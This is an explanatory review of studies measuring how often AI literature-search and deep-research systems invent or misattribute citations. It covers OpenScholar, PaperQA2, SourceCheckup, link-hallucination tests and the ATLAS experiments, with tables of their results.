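The nonprofit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) and the University of Washington built OpenScholar, which answers questions about scientific literature. The paper about it appeared in *Nature* in February 2026 (Ai2, *Now in Nature*, 2026). In the 2024 preprint by Asai and colleagues, the system searches 45 million open-access papers, split into 234 million passages of 250 words, as well as the Semantic Scholar database and academic websites. It then reranks the passages it finds, keeps no more than three per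 paper, and gives the model the top ten for questions that require several papers.

The model then checks and revises its own work:

1. It writes a draft with citations.
2. It writes up to three comments on the draft, for example that the answer covers only one type of experiment. If something is missing, it also writes a new search query, and the software fetches more passages.
3. It revises the draft for each comment in turn.
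4. It looks for claims that need a source but lack one, and adds citations from the retrieved passages.

The loop of comments and revisions doesn't always help. Removing it lowered GPT-4o's citation score from 39.5 to 31.0 out of 100, but slightly raised the score of OpenScholar's own 8-billion-parameter model, from 47.9 to 50.2.

Asai and colleagues also had models answer without retrieval and list the papers they relied on, then checked whether those papers existed.

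| | Computer science: papers cited per answer | Invented | Biomedicine: papers cited per answer | Invented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 5.20 | 92.1% | 5.58 | 97.6% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 6.14 | 78.1% | 6.98 | 96.6% |
| GPT-4o | 5.74 | 78.7% | 5.24 | 94.8% |
| OpenScholar, 8 billion | 9.65 | 0% | 6.25 | 0% |

The preprint's abstract gives GPT-4o's rate as 78–90%, lower than the 94.8% in the table for biomedicine. Both figures are far above the 6–29% that Linardon and colleagues found when GPT-4o wrote reviews on three mental disorders. Asai and colleagues used expert-written questions about specialized research, whose relevant papers are probably rarer in the training text. The two teams may also have differed in how closely a title had to match.

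OpenScholar's zero rate of fabricated citations follows largely from its design, since it cites passages that the software has already found. The result doesn't show that the model itself became less prone to inventing papers. When Abu Ahmad and colleagues tested the same model without documents, only about 31% of its references were real, the same share as for its base model.

#### What the experts preferred

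Asai and colleagues also compared OpenScholar's answers with people's. Doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers wrote answers to 108 questions in their own fields, spending about an hour on each. Sixteen experts then compared these answers with those from three systems.

| | Preferred to the human answer | Tied | Rated useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without retrieval | 31.9% | 13.8% | 69.7% |
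| OpenScholar, 8 billion | 50.8% | 12.3% | 72.1% |
| OpenScholar with GPT-4o | 70.0% | 6.8% | 80.0% |

The experts mainly liked OpenScholar's broader coverage. Its answers were also much longer, averaging 1,447 and 706 words for the two versions, compared with 424 for the human answers, according to Times Higher Education's *New chatbot 'outperforms PhDs on literature reviews'*. But length doesn't fully explain their preference. When Asai and colleagues shortened 50 of the GPT-4o version's answers to about 330 words, the experts still preferred them or called it a tie 75% of the time.

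These preferences are weak evidence about fabrication, because the experts didn't grade the accuracy of the citations and spent only about five minutes on each comparison. When GPT-4o answered without retrieval, they rated its answers useful almost as often as the smaller OpenScholar's, even though most of the papers GPT-4o cited in the earlier test did not exist.

### Real papers that don't support the claim

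A citation can fail even if the paper exists. Suppose that an answer claims that taking statins before heart bypass surgery reduces atrial fibrillation.

| Failure | Example of a bad citation | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| The paper does not exist | A plausible title that matches no publication | Search for the title |
| The paper exists but does not support the claim | A real trial of statins before surgery that measured only cholesterol | Read the paper |
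| The passage is irrelevant | A passage about river sediment | Compare the subjects |

A source is fabricated only if the paper doesn't exist. A claim that the cited paper doesn't support may be fabricated, or it may be true but have the wrong citation. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, a paper on health information, adds that a source can exist and support a claim but still be inadequate for the reader's purpose, for example because it is out of date.

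OpenScholar is much better at citing papers that exist than at citing papers that support its statements. Its citation score is an F1 score, which combines recall (the share of statements needing a source that are supported by their citations) and precision (the share of citations that are relevant and necessary). On computer science questions, the 8-billion-parameter version scored 47.9 out of 100, compared with 0.1 for GPT-4o without retrieval. The score may be too strict, because it treats each sentence separately and a citation in a neighboring sentence often covers the same claim.

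#### PaperQA2

In *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge*, Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues (2024) had people check the citations. They built PaperQA2, an agent in which a language model decides which tool to use next. It can search for papers, follow citations from one paper to another, and search again if it finds too little. A model then summarizes each passage in light of the question and scores its relevance, and the model that writes the answer gets these summaries instead of the original passages.

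Researchers used PaperQA2 to write 240 articles about human genes. Experts then graded statements from these and from the matching Wikipedia articles, without knowing which source each came from.

| | PaperQA2 | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Cited and supported | 83.0% | 61.5% |
| Cited but unsupported | 13.5% | 24.9% |
| No citation | 3.5% | 13.6% |

PaperQA2 had 23 unsupported statements out of 171. Twelve contradicted their sources or went beyond them, 10 were probably true according to a different source in the article, and one was trivial. So about 7% of all its statements misrepresented the evidence, compared with 15% for Wikipedia. The word "superhuman" in the title needs some care, because volunteers write Wikipedia's gene articles and a specialist's review might be harder to beat.

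PaperQA2 also declined more often than people did. Skarlinski and colleagues wrote 248 multiple-choice questions about hard-to-find details in recent papers, with "insufficient information" as one option. PaperQA2 answered 66.0% correctly and chose that option for 21.9%, so it got about 12% wrong. Biologists with doctorates or in doctoral programs, who had a week and any online tools they wanted, answered 67.7% of all the questions correctly and 73.8% of those they attempted, which implies they got about 24% of all the questions wrong.

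PaperQA2 found about as many answers as the biologists but made half as many mistakes. A retrieval system can decide whether to answer by checking if the passages contain an answer, whereas a closed-book model has to rely on some internal sign of what it knows.

#### SourceCheckup

Chatbots for the general public have done worse. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on 800 medical questions in *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*. Their software, SourceCheckup, splits each response into statements and has a language model judge whether the cited sources support them. The sources did not fully support 50% to 90% of responses, depending on the model, and contradicted some of them.

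GPT-4o with web search left about 30% of its statements unsupported, and nearly half of its responses contained at least one such statement. The unsupported statements probably cluster in certain responses. If each statement had an independent 30% chance of being unsupported, a response with five statements would be fully supported only 17% of the time (0.7⁵).

The judgments seem fairly reliable. In an earlier round with five models, the automatic judge agreed with the doctors' consensus more often than the doctors agreed with one another, according to Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI). Four of those five models also made up a significant proportion of their sources.

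### Research agents that search the web

Several companies now offer "deep research" agents, which run many web searches and write long reports with links. These agents can still invent sources if the software doesn't restrict their links to pages they have opened.

Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested whether the links worked. When a link didn't work, they looked for the page in the Wayback Machine, a large archive of old web pages, and counted the link as stale if the archive had a copy and as hallucinated if it did not. The table shows five of the ten systems in their main comparison.

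| System | Hallucinated links | Stale links |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, deep research | 13.3% | 5.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, ordinary search | 4.8% | 1.1% |
| OpenAI deep research | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| GPT-4o, ordinary search | 8.8% | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, ordinary search | 3.2% | 5.2% |

A system that cites pages from a search index should occasionally link to one that has since disappeared. GPT-4o had no such stale links, which suggests that it made up the addresses that failed.

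Rao and colleagues report that deep research agents hallucinated 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for models with ordinary search. But they tested only two agents, and Gemini's produced almost three quarters of the links. OpenAI's agent hallucinated fewer links than six of the eight models with ordinary search, so the high average reflects Gemini's design more than deep research in general.

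The team describes its estimates as conservative, but one source of error would inflate them. The archive doesn't cover the whole web, so a real page that went offline without being archived would count as hallucinated.

Broken links were easy to fix. Rao and colleagues gave three models a small program that checks links. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 could use it while writing, and Gemini 2.5 Pro used it in a separate step afterward. The share of broken links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The much smaller GPT-5 nano benefited less. It ran the program but kept proposing links the program had already flagged, and 7.5% of its final links were still broken.

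#### Working links, unsupported claims

A working link may still lead to a page that doesn't support the claim. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, measured all three kinds of failure in reports by 14 models. Software tested whether each link opened, and a language model judged whether the page was on the right subject and whether it supported the claim. These are five of the results:

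| Model | Link works | Relevant page | Claim supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| OSS-120B (open model) | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

GPT-5.4 almost always linked to a real page on the right subject, but the linked pages supported fewer than half of its claims. A reader who opened the links without checking the claims against them would think the claims were much better supported than they are. All 14 models predate GPT-6 and Gemini 4, so the best current agents may do better.

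When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool uses from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6, while links remained just as likely to work. The team suggests that models mix up facts when they have to combine too many pages, which would fit the decline that Asai and colleagues saw beyond ten passages.

Some of the apparent errors may come from the scoring. When one citation follows several sentences, the software applies it to all of them, even if it belongs only to the last. Longer reports may contain more such passages. The judge also counted a claim as unsupported when the evidence was uncertain, and the team checked only 50 to 100 of its verdicts by hand. These problems could lower the percentages for every model, but they don't obviously explain why Claude Opus 4.5 did so much better than GPT-5.4.

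*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) examined where such errors arise in three open research systems, in which an orchestrator coordinates several agents. In the two systems with stronger models, the main problem was citation errors by the orchestrator rather than hallucination by the agents under it. The system with a smaller model hallucinated at every stage. Three systems are too few to establish a trend, but the result fits the other measurements, in which better models cite real pages but still get the claims wrong.

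### A retrieval model pretrained on papers

Developers can combine retrieval with scientific training. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models in Scientific Document Reasoning* (Munikoti, Acharya and colleagues, Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, 2024) compared two versions of ATLAS, a model trained together with its search component. One was trained on web pages and Wikipedia, and the other, ATLAS-Science, on scientific papers. Both then searched the same collection of papers.

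The models had to name the field of a paper from its title and abstract. Munikoti and colleagues scored relevance as the share of retrieved passages that came from the same field as the paper. They scored diversity as the number of different passages divided by the total number retrieved.

| | Accuracy | Relevance | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main task, ATLAS | 84.42% | 0.06 | 0.00005 |
| Main task, ATLAS-Science | 84.70% | 0.05 | 0.00008 |
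| Second task, ATLAS | 59.10% | 0.07 | 0.0006 |
| Second task, ATLAS-Science | 57.80% | 0.05 | 0.001 |

Munikoti and colleagues write that relevance and diversity improved slightly with scientific pretraining, but in their table relevance fell on both tasks and only diversity rose. They conclude that scientific pretraining "does not alleviate the risk of evidence fabrication".

They use "fabricated evidence" to mean real passages that have nothing to do with the question. For a biology paper, ATLAS retrieved passages about a Mississippi coastal island, medieval history and power-plant emissions.

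The search had failed almost completely in both versions. The collection covers 19 fields, so passages picked at random would match about 5% of the time if the fields were equally common. Munikoti and colleagues also noticed that the top 20 passages were identical for different questions. If the software retrieved 20 passages for each of the 68,147 questions in the main task, a diversity of 0.00005 means it returned only about 70 different passages in total.

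The task probably encouraged this. The title and abstract were already in the prompt, so the model could name the field without reading anything else, and T5, a similar model with no retrieval, scored 83.33%. Training therefore put little pressure on the search component to improve. The models were also tiny by current standards, at 220 million weights, and ATLAS-Science started from a version of T5 that had already been trained on web text. The experiment shows that scientific pretraining did not fix a broken search, but it provides very little evidence about whether it would help a working one.

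### Does domain training still help once the model has the documents?

OpenScholar provides better evidence because its search works. Asai and colleagues removed one part of the system at a time and tested the rest on computer science questions. In the "without training" version, they used the ordinary Llama 3.1 model in the same system.

| OpenScholar, 8 billion weights | Correctness | Citation score |
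|---|---|---|
| Full system | 51.3 | 47.9 |
| Without training | 49.4 | 42.3 |
| Without the second ranking | 49.6 | 28.2 |
| Without the final citation check | 49.3 | 44.0 |

Even when the model had the documents, training raised its citation score by 5.6 points. Training also made the model better at handling long prompts. With many passages in the prompt, the ordinary Llama's citation score dropped to as low as 10, while the trained model's stayed around 40.

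But this wasn't training on a corpus of papers. The 130,000 examples included questions with answers, comments on drafts and revised drafts, most of which a larger Llama model had generated by running the OpenScholar system. Only half the examples were scientific, and the rest were general instructions. The training taught the model to write from supplied passages rather than to recall facts. That would also explain why Abu Ahmad and colleagues saw no gain in its share of real references when they gave it no documents.

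A larger general model did about as well or better without this training. In the same system, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, with no extra training, scored 45.9 for citations on the computer science questions, just below the trained 8-billion-parameter model. It did better than the smaller model by 5 to 12 points on the other three sets of questions that required several papers.

Scientific text may be more useful for training the search than for training the language model. Asai and colleagues trained their embedding network further on papers, and trained the model for the second ranking on questions generated from abstracts. Removing the second ranking lowered the citation score by almost 20 points, more than three times the effect of training the language model. However, they compared it with no second ranking, so the result doesn't show whether a general ranking model would have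 worked just as well.
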